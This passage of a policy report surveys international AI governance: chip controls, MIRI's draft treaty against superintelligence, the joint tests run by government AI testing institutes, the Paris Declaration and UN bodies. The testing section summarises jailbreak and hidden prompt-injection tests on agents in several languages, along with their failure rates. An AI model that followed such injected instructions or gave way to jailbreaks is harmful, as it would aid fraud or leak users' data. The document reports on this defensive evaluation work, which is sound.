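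If members of an AI agency controlled the supply of chips, they could penalise a state without relying on the Security Council. Like other trade limits, chip restrictions would act slowly and work best against states that import the technology. The 2015 nuclear deal was designed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, which left time to negotiate. Brundage warns that the equivalent period for some dangerous changes to an AI system could be hours or less. No export ban works that fast, so the agency would need an agreed right to demand a temporary halt, which Baker and colleagues list among the stronger responses to suspicious findings.

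### The example state under inspection

Suppose the example state's data centre holds 20,000 chips. Under Belfield's plan, the state would need the same kind of law as under a chemical-style treaty. One of the five regulators could keep a register of the chips and compare it with the exporters' records, and visiting inspectors would carry out the remaining checks.

They would not have to examine every chip. If they choose serial numbers from the register at random:

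chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − share of chips missing)^(number checked)

If 1,000 chips, or 5%, had gone missing, checking 60 would reveal it about 95% of the time. If only 200 were missing, inspectors would have to check about 300 for the same confidence. Either check would take a few days at most. Inspectors would find it much harder to establish what the remaining chips were doing. Until better tools exist, they would depend on power readings, the operator's logs and conversations with staff.

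So far this demands much less of the state than an IAIO audit would. But Belfield's chip agreement would also require certified national regulation, so the state could pass every inspection and still lose its imports because its regulator was too weak. It would make sense to count agency inspections that a state had requested towards its certificate.

The state would also risk being blamed for a company's violation. To decide whether a government was behind one, Baker and colleagues suggest expecting host governments to detect and report violations on their territory, and treating silence as a possible sign of complicity. That is reasonable for China or the United States, but a regulator with five staff might stay silent because it didn't notice the violation. Gomes's sequence of responses is safer for such a state: first a duty to fix the problem under closer monitoring, then suspension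 of its certificate, and referral to other governments only after serious or repeated violations.

In return, the state could expect training and access to computing power, since Belfield's proposed agency would share the IAEA's duty to spread benefits as well as its duty to inspect. The French commission proposed a "1% AI" fund for computing infrastructure in developing countries. Scher and Thiergart, by contrast, would make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries and having other countries rent them remotely. The example state might then be easier to oversee because it would no longer have a data centre, but its government would also lose the tax revenue.

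A charge on chip buyers could cover part of the agency's cost. A charge of 0.1% on a $30,000 chip is $30, which would raise $60 million a year on sales of two million chips, a little under half the test-ban organisation's budget. This would spare poor states most of the bill, and the income would continue even if the United States or China paid its dues late. Chip companies would have to agree to collect the charge, or their governments would have to require it.

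## A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence, and its monitoring agency

Belfield's agency would inspect the training of frontier models but let it continue. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) drafted a treaty that would stop most of it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, which first published the draft in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. The halt would therefore last until researchers had shown, over several years, that they could make such systems safe, which might take decades.

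The draft defines *artificial superintelligence* as any AI so far beyond human ability that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that, so the treaty limits training instead. Its members would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

### Limits on training and on chips

| Computing used | Rule |
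|---|---|
| Training, up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Training, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report and approval |
| Training, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts at the level where Trager and colleagues would have required only a licence. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level. People could keep using those models but not substantially retrain them.

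Before a training run in the middle band, the developer would have to show the agency all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors on site would then both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. The agency could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, including for runs above the ban threshold.

Members would also have to declare every *covered chip cluster*, meaning any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own such a cluster by accident. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, have fast links between them or work together on a task.

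An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a low-precision format. If it works at half that rate, 390 of them would reach the ban in 30 days:

390 chips × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 2.59 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

Larger clusters would get there much faster, so governments would register them first.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach the ban | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
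| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

These dates come from an appendix, while the treaty text itself gives members 120 days to find every covered cluster and bring it under monitoring. That deadline looks unrealistic for the smallest clusters. Satellites can pick out a site with 10,000 chips, but finding a rack of 20 in an office would require sales records, informers or a search.

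The draft also estimates that between 100,000 and a million H100s have already been smuggled into China. Even 100,000 of them in one hidden data centre would be enough to break the ban within a few hours.

### An agency led by Washington and Beijing

A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers and coordinate the inspections. An Executive Council would oversee it, at first with only two members, the United States and China. The council would appoint the agency's director-general and act by consensus, and either member could veto the agency's decisions. In an emergency the director-general could change a training limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

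An earlier version of the draft spread power much more widely.

| | Earlier version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with others possible |
| Decisions | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Role of other members | Yearly conference sets policy and the budget, one vote each | May suggest amendments and attend a review every three years |
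| Regular budget | All members pay, on a scale based on the UN's | Council members pay |

The newer arrangement is presumably easier for the two powers to accept. Poor states would not have to pay for the new agency, but they would lose their vote. The agency would also depend on funding from the two powers, both of which have paid the nuclear agency late. If either stopped paying, the new agency could lose about half its income.

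Inspectors would monitor declared clusters continuously, using cameras, power readings and the other methods Baker and colleagues reviewed. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. This puts the burden of proof on the owner, which makes sense while the monitoring tools are immature but could shut down a lot of harmless computing.

Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, which an accused state cannot do under the chemical weapons treaty.

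The draft relies on spying to fill this gap. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, using their own satellites and intelligence services, and the agency would have to give both of them everything it learned. All members would promise not to interfere with one another's monitoring satellites. Other governments would have no right to the same information and would have to trust each great power to expose the other, as Baker and colleagues suggested.

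### Restricting research

Limits on computing power would soon become ineffective if researchers kept finding ways to build equally capable AI with less of it. The treaty would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on more efficient chips, which would make a data centre easier to hide. The agency would class each topic as *controlled*, meaning that governments must monitor it, or *banned*. Members would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

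Each member would need an office that knew the country's AI researchers and could punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where former AI developers worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, which is few enough to follow. However, a researcher's home government could supervise the interview, and someone on a secret state project would be unlikely to admit it with an official in the room. Confidential reporting channels, and asylum for informers and their families, would be more useful then.

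### Six stages

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. They sketch one way to reach it:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
2. They open secure lines between senior officials, exchange yearly confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of large training runs. Other countries start to disclose their data centres voluntarily.
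3. The two negotiate limits and test ways to verify them on each other.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Members use the pause to work on safety, unemployment, misuse and concentration of power.
6. Development resumes, once members have solutions.

This order resembles the history of nuclear arms control, and the early steps would be worth taking even if the later ones never happened. The two governments held talks in 2026 but had not agreed on a limit on training by December.

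Under this sequence, smaller states have little to do until the rules are nearly finished. They join the disclosures in the second stage and make commitments in the third, by which time the United States and China would have designed the forms and tested the inspections.

### What smaller members would owe and receive

A state with few chips would have the same duties as one with millions. It would have to ban the training and research that the treaty prohibits, find every covered cluster, and send the agency a register of the chips, with serial numbers where possible. It would have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips. If another member raised a concern, the state would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain, compared with ten days under the chemical weapons treaty.

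Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move to a monitored site, though the owners could keep the chips and use them remotely. For a university, this would be much like renting chips from a cloud company. A government could compensate owners, or offer cheap electricity to those who moved early.

The main benefit of membership would be permission to buy chips and run existing models on them. The treaty would normally forbid sales to non-members, but they could still rent monitored chips in member states. Members would not be assured a supply of chipmaking machines, because a state might build up a chip industry and then leave the treaty.

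The draft allows governments to bring in outside help to find their chips, but it does not create a fund to pay for it. The earlier version let members make voluntary contributions for training, test facilities and safe uses of AI, with joint activities loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's network of nuclear security support centres, where countries train their own staff and share expertise. The current budget clause leaves this out. Restoring it would cost little, but donors tend to direct voluntary contributions according to their own interests, as they have under Resolution 1540.

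If a member broke the rules, the council could order closer monitoring, make the member give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. The draft does not require the council to treat a government that missed a cluster differently from one that hid one.

### Force against states inside and outside

Under the draft's article on *protective actions*, a member could act against any state, including a non-member, on credible evidence that the state was trying to build superintelligence or about to start. Members should normally try trade restrictions, sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council first. After that they could sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre. They could not annex territory or overthrow the government, and would have to publish their reasons and stop once the danger had passed. The council would review each action afterwards.

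Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the proposal as a defensive military coalition and compares it with former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. The comparison explains why rivals might cooperate, but a defensive alliance normally responds to an attack, and training a model is not an attack. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Whether states may strike before an attack is already disputed, and applying the right to AI training would extend it much further.

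Members would also agree not to retaliate against a justified strike, but non-members would have made no such promise. If a non-member had nuclear weapons, destroying its data centre could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

The draft cites the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. Those attacks also show a risk of using force, because inspectors then lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium. Bombing a data centre would destroy chips, but copies of a model might survive elsewhere, and inspectors would probably lose the access they needed to look for them.

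A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It would then face the same threats as any other non-member. A member would therefore lose even more by leaving this treaty than by leaving Belfield's chip agreement.

### The example state

The example state's data centre holds 20,000 chips. If they were all H100s, they could reach the level that requires approval in about eight minutes and the banned level in about 14 hours. The agency would therefore monitor the site from the first day.

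Foreign inspectors would stay at the data centre, so the state's five regulators would not have to monitor it themselves. The United States and China would pay for the agency. The government would need a new law and an office for research controls. In so small a state, one of the same five regulators would probably staff that office, and might know every AI researcher in the country.

The government would have more difficulty with chips outside the data centre. Suppose the national university has three servers with eight H100s each in one building. Those 24 chips make a covered cluster, so the university would have to move them, perhaps to the data centre a few miles away. The regulator could find them by asking the university. A company that had bought 24 chips second-hand would be harder to find, and if a foreign intelligence service found the chips first, the government would have 36 hours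 to respond to an accusation it might not understand.

The data centre could keep selling access to existing models but would lose customers who wanted to train new ones. Its chips might hold their value longer, though, since nobody could legally design better ones. This would also weaken the pressure that a chip embargo puts on countries outside the treaty, because their existing chips would stay useful longer.

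If the state stayed outside the treaty, it could not normally import replacement chips, and its 20,000 unmonitored chips would make it an obvious suspect. It could legally refuse to join, but a small state would be unlikely to take the risk.

### Is the danger great enough?

A ban would have major drawbacks. The limit is well below the size of today's leading models, so it would stop the development not only of superintelligence but also of better general-purpose AI and the medicine and science that might come from it. Experts also disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is.

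Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments act. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training. They doubt defences would keep up, since an engineered disease may be cheaper to make than to stop. They also doubt AI systems could quickly solve the safety problem themselves, because people would first have to trust those systems to do it.

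The case for the treaty depends heavily on how likely extinction is without it. If the chance is 10% and the treaty would halve it, the gain is five percentage points, which would justify enormous sacrifices. If the chance is 0.1%, the gain is 0.05 points, and the added risk of a war over a data centre could be larger. The treaty might also reduce the danger by much less than half if a great power cheated. People who accept MIRI's view of the danger can reasonably support the plan, while those who think the risk is small or very uncertain have better reason to prefer the licences and inspections in the earlier proposals.

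Another drawback is that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing. The draft responds that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This compares the treaty with the worst case, but ordinary licensing might prevent such a concentration of power with much less surveillance.

### Would the United States and China agree?

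Neither government has shown any sign of accepting a ban. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), issued by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Others wanted more control, but most did not call for anything close to a ban. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

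Aguirre, who heads the institute, went further and called on every country to halt development of the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. In the same statement, he asked for licensing, criminal liability for executives and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets. Each government could adopt most of this without a treaty or Chinese agreement, but one country's halt would not bind developers elsewhere.

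Supporters of the treaty expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger. They may, and the draft would then give both powers strong protections, including a veto and their own inspectors. Those protections would also make the agency easy to paralyse. Since both countries' inspectors must approve every medium-sized training run, either country could hold up the other's legitimate research during an unrelated dispute over trade or Taiwan.

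### Would the limits hold?

The draft assumes that, without a research ban, the computing needed for a given capability would fall by two-thirds a year. At that rate, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would come within the 10²⁴ limit in just over four years. At that point, 16 unmonitored chips could produce it in two years. Progress can also be sudden. By one estimate, the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

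The treaty would slow this research and lower the limits when necessary. The agency would test models from approved runs to see how capable a model a given amount of computing can now produce. This would catch progress that developers declared, but inspectors might find no trace of a small group using a new idea on ordinary computers. Lower limits would also require monitoring smaller clusters, and national authorities, including the example state's five regulators, would be mainly responsible for finding them.

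Existing models are a more immediate problem. The draft mainly controls training because, in August 2025, models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Models now write much of the leading companies' code, so a research ban that relies on interviewing a few thousand people would miss work done by thousands of copies of a model. A treaty signed today would probably also have to monitor what existing models do. Scher and colleagues expected this monitoring to require more invasive controls, and warned that delay could make their plan less effective.

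### Fixing today's inequality in place

Countries that already have strong models would keep them, while latecomers could not train their own. The council could cap the world's production of chips, and a developing country would struggle to get the equipment to start its own chip industry. Two governments would decide when these restrictions ended.

The treaty is fairer than the nuclear one in that its training limits apply to everyone. American and Chinese companies would give up the most, and the gap in capability between their models and everyone else's might stop growing. Anyone could still run already released models on a small enough number of chips. If the treaty worked, states without an AI industry would gain as much safety as the United States.

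The yearly conference in the earlier version could still give other members a say over the budget and the conditions for lifting the halt, even if the two powers kept their veto over inspections on their own soil. Small states would have more reason to accept possibly permanent limits on their own development if they had some control over how long those limits lasted.

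## The international network of government AI testing institutes

None of the three AI agencies described so far exists, but some governments already test AI models. Since November 2024 they have compared methods through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of testing offices. Its *Mission statement* (2024), issued at the launch in San Francisco, describes the members as technical organisations. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name, renaming the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

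The network still had its original ten members in July 2026: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and China, India and all Latin American countries are not members. Counting every EU state, the network represents 35 countries, which leaves 158 UN members unrepresented.

The institutes started with very different budgets. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, Canada set aside C$50 million over five years, and the US Congress allowed its institute up to $10 million for 2024. The network launched with more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, but this money did not pay for shared testing. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety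 Institutes*, from the think tank IAPS, suggested that joint funding could pay for a secretariat and help members that lack resources.

Members also want different things from the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the American institute takes part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will argue there for US interests. A government outside the network might reasonably wonder whether the network would give it neutral advice about American models.

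### How an institute gets a model to test

An institute tests models for dangerous capabilities, develops new tests and advises its government.

Testers can try an open or released model without special permission. But a released model's safeguards may block dangerous requests, so testers need a version without safeguards to find out what the model could do if somebody removed them. They also need the developer's cooperation to study a closed model's weights or to test a model before its release.

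In most countries, developers can refuse to let a government institute test their models. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the American and British institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model in 2024. But Britain already seemed to be moving away from making such access compulsory. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill for access has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Its agreements also do little for other members of the network. If a company gives British testers access, Kenya's office still has none unless the company agrees to that too.

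An institute with permission to test a model may still be unable to test it thoroughly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define "appropriate". The EU's AI Office has new enforcement powers, so it is better placed than most institutes to insist on a generous interpretation of the word.

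### Three joint tests

The network ran its joint tests mainly to improve testing methods, and most of the tests used models that anyone could download. The results therefore show more about how well governments can work together than about the most dangerous models.

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same public tests. On school mathematics problems, Singapore first reported 89.9% correct, while the United States reported 96.4%. The teams compared their code and found they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on how long its working could be. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

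On a reading test, the American institute scored the same model at 82.7%, Singapore's at 77.5% and Britain's at 73.3%. The gap arose largely because the American institute had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions, not because anyone had made a mistake. If a treaty had restricted every model that scored above 80%, the United States would have restricted this one and the other two countries would not have. An agreement that relies on test scores would have to specify the instructions and settings as well as the test.

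Singapore led a larger exercise on whether safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay. A full set had 699 prompts on violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Native speakers checked the models' answers.

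Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though generally within 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In several languages, including Kiswahili and Cantonese, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by some of the harmful instructions. The main results came from a single run in each language, so small differences between languages mean little.

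The next exercise covered *agents*, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Its results came out alongside a network meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). One group of institutes gave two models simulated tools and tested them on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks openly asked for help with fraud. Others were innocent requests, but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction, or the agent might leak private information.

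Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the larger model behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and the smaller one in about 23%. These figures slightly overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not complete it.

The Canadian team, which examined the results in Farsi, found that hidden malicious instructions often worked less well than in English, apparently because the models were worse at using tools in Farsi, not because they were more cautious. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. A government that tested a model once in its own language and found it harmless could therefore be wrong to assume that the next version is harmless too.

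The institutes also tried using other AI models to mark the agents' behaviour. Their marks differed from those of human markers in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the model and language, and were usually too lenient. The models did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Automatic marking would save the most work for countries with few testers, but it is least reliable in some of the languages those countries need.

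Britain, Australia and the EU ran a separate test of hacking skills on two open models. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process made almost no difference to its success, but mistakes in the tests affected the results. One task named a file that didn't exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. An evaluator who looked only at the final score would have underestimated the model's ability.

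Seah and colleagues call this the largest exercise the network had run, and their report names 70 contributors. The United States did not take part in this exercise or the language test, although the hacking test used software its institute had written. A country does not need a large institute to contribute something the others lack. Kenya, for example, wrote ten of the fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation, translated and checked the Kiswahili material, and helped analyse the hacking results.

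### The 2026 guidance

In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests that a computer marks and is for *third-party evaluators*, organisations that test models they did not build.

Evaluators should first decide what they want to measure and why, then choose an existing test that measures it. They should try different instructions and settings to get a fair picture of the model's ability, but set some questions aside for the final score. Otherwise they may tune their instructions to the questions used for scoring. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. Evaluators should run a small trial before the full test, keep complete records and read some of the model's answers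 to look for cheating or technical faults.

These proportions can be a problem for small tests. If an evaluator has 200 questions and keeps 50 for the final score, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14

Such a test could not reliably distinguish a model that gets 50% of the questions right from one that gets 70%. The guidance allows evaluators with large question sets to use a smaller share for tuning.

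The guidance leaves out many of the tests that matter most for dangerous capabilities, including attempts to break safeguards and studies of whether a model helps people to do harm. It also does not cover the special problems of testing agents, how to build a new test, or how to interpret the results. A five-person regulator would need the most help with the last two.

Members have tried to fill some of these gaps separately. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a French paper that advises evaluators with few resources to ask which decision a test will inform, start with a quick version, and test further only if that finds something. The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) argues that evaluators should be open about their methods, except for material that could help an attacker. The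 network plans to cover AI agents next.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, most of them by video. The meeting produced a declaration, which the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents as a foundation for safe adoption of AI. The declaration builds on several earlier promises, including the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models".

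The table separates the text's firm promises from its much weaker language, using the version in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| Subject | What signatories commit to | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A common framework for evaluating frontier models; publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format; a shared public repository | Which tests to use, and by when |
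| Developers' duties | Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks; being able to shut down models they control | Outside testing, which they will support "where appropriate" |
| Incidents | Sharing information and early warnings | Whether a new mechanism would help, and what it would cover |
| Accountability | Governments offer whistleblowers confidential channels | Who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders |

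None of these commitments comes with a penalty or an inspector. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. That criticism is fair, but the promise to publish results in one format could still be useful, because outsiders could see whether a company had kept it.

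In the declaration, signatories "recognize the role" that the network can play in making test methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions, but they give it no new duties or money.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four research or civil-society groups. By the next day, the Dutch list had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and dropped Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The French and Dutch texts call for urgent progress on verification, but the Canadian text leaves that word out.

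The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Only four of the network's ten members were on the Dutch list, and Kenya was not among them. A common testing framework would therefore begin without the governments of the two leading AI countries or two of the largest American developers.

### What a state without an institute gets

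Countries outside the network have no duties to it and face no penalties from it. They get its published methods and free software, but not a regular bulletin about current models like the one a shared laboratory could provide.

The example state's regulators could start with Moonshot, Singapore's open-source testing program, which includes the prompts from the language exercise. If an official took five minutes to translate each of the 699 prompts and two minutes to judge each answer, testing one model in the national language would take about 82 hours, or two working weeks for one person. An office of five could realistically do this. The test could show whether a popular chatbot gives advice on fraud when asked in the local language, but not whether a frontier model could help someone design a disease.

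The regulators could also add prompts about local scams, since the same answer can be low-risk in one country and dangerous in another, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, has already worked with partner institutes in nine Asia-Pacific countries to develop a method for finding cultural bias, and its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* invites others to adapt the method. The state could ask to join a similar exercise. Tests in local languages also had support at the Bridgetown summit.

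A state with little testing capacity could ask for a seat in the network, though the membership has not grown since 2024. It might be more practical for the state to share a seat with its neighbours, as the EU's members do, because one regional office could employ a few full-time evaluators.

Signing the Paris Declaration would be easier, since it is open to new endorsements and Sierra Leone signed without a seat in the network. The state would have to give whistleblowers a confidential channel, which could be the most useful part for its regulators, because an engineer at the data centre could tell them things they would not find in the operator's logs. However, companies promise to follow safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so the state would first have to adopt some, perhaps by recognising another country's.

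The example state could not make the network test a particular model or make an institute hand over confidential results. It also could not count on a warning after an incident. The declaration refers to sharing information between companies and government, between governments, or among companies, so a developer could tell only its home government and still claim to have met its commitment. The state could legally question the owner of a data centre on its own territory, but if the danger came from an unreleased model in California, the state would have to wait for somebody to publish the results.

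## The United Nations route: scientific panel, Global Dialogue and the Bridgetown summit

In 2025 the UN created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue. All 193 UN members can take part in the Dialogue, while the testing institutes' network has ten members. A small state can join the Dialogue without having to offer any expertise. But neither UN body tests models or inspects data centres, and neither can order a government or a company to do anything. In autumn 2026 several governments and the UN secretary-general proposed going further.

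### Why the UN began without an agency

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the AI Advisory Body, a group of outside experts, to advise on the international governance of AI. Its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a global fund, a framework for sharing training data, and a small AI office in the UN secretariat.

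The experts considered proposing an international agency but decided against it for the time being because large international institutions are hard to build. They preferred several light bodies that worked together. They added that this judgement could change if the risks became more acute, and that harder jobs might then be needed, including monitoring, verification, enforcement and emergency response.

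Starting with a panel and a dialogue had an advantage for states without AI expertise. A foreign ministry that has never discussed AI abroad would be in a weak position to negotiate an inspectorate's powers, and these two bodies could help it prepare. The disadvantage was delay, since developers released several generations of models while the UN was setting them up.

All UN members endorsed the panel and the dialogue in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on digital technology. The General Assembly created both in a single resolution on 26 August 2025, according to the OECD's *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

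### Forty scientists and a two-day meeting

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. Guterres chose the candidates, and the General Assembly approved them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and 72 members did not vote.

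UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. The panel publishes a yearly report and shorter briefs summarising existing research. It doesn't test models and can't demand data from developers, so it faces the same limit it found for government experts, who mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

Governments have less control over this panel than over the UN's climate panel, whose member governments review drafts and approve the summary line by line. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that these countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominations. Richer states strongly opposed any way for governments to influence it. Nearly everyone wanted to keep large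 technology companies from influencing the panel, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones.

A climate assessment takes six or seven years, so the AI panel would have been too slow to be useful if it had copied that process. But governments find it harder to ignore a report they have approved line by line.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for two days a year, half as often as the advisers had recommended. Governments use it to exchange experience with companies, researchers and civil society, but do not negotiate. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, note that the UN gave it no new money from the regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and existing staff. They wanted its first two meetings to produce a "roadmap" with six annexes, including a common method for evaluating frontier models, but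 governments would have to negotiate those annexes elsewhere.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations attended, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Attendance is the Dialogue's clearest achievement so far. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

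### The Call for Control

In September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

Norway and Finland published their "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September. Its signatories asked for three things:

1. Companies should adopt open safety procedures, with compulsory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
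2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has scientific expertise and evaluators it can trust.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The last of these tasks would let a technical finding trigger an emergency meeting, so somebody would have to set the thresholds and notice when a model crossed one. If a developer found that an unreleased model could help design a disease and told nobody, the institution would have no reason to call a meeting. It would therefore depend heavily on the testing and incident reports in the first two requests. Governments could also disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold, as they did about whether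 China had tested a nuclear device at Lop Nor.

The Call's signatories agreed only to explore an institution and did not promise to obey one. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) therefore overstates the Call by describing it as seeking binding government oversight.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) initially listed 20 states and the European Commission as signatories. They included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, as well as Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, India or Japan. By 20 November, 32 states had signed.

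### The Security Council and Singapore's convention

Two days after the Call appeared, France convened the Security Council to hear from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons and to work out how to verify what models can do. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

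The United States refused, and according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, warned against exclusive groups, and urged governments to promote open-source models. Open-source models are the easiest for poor states to use and test, but nobody can withdraw one once a danger becomes clear.

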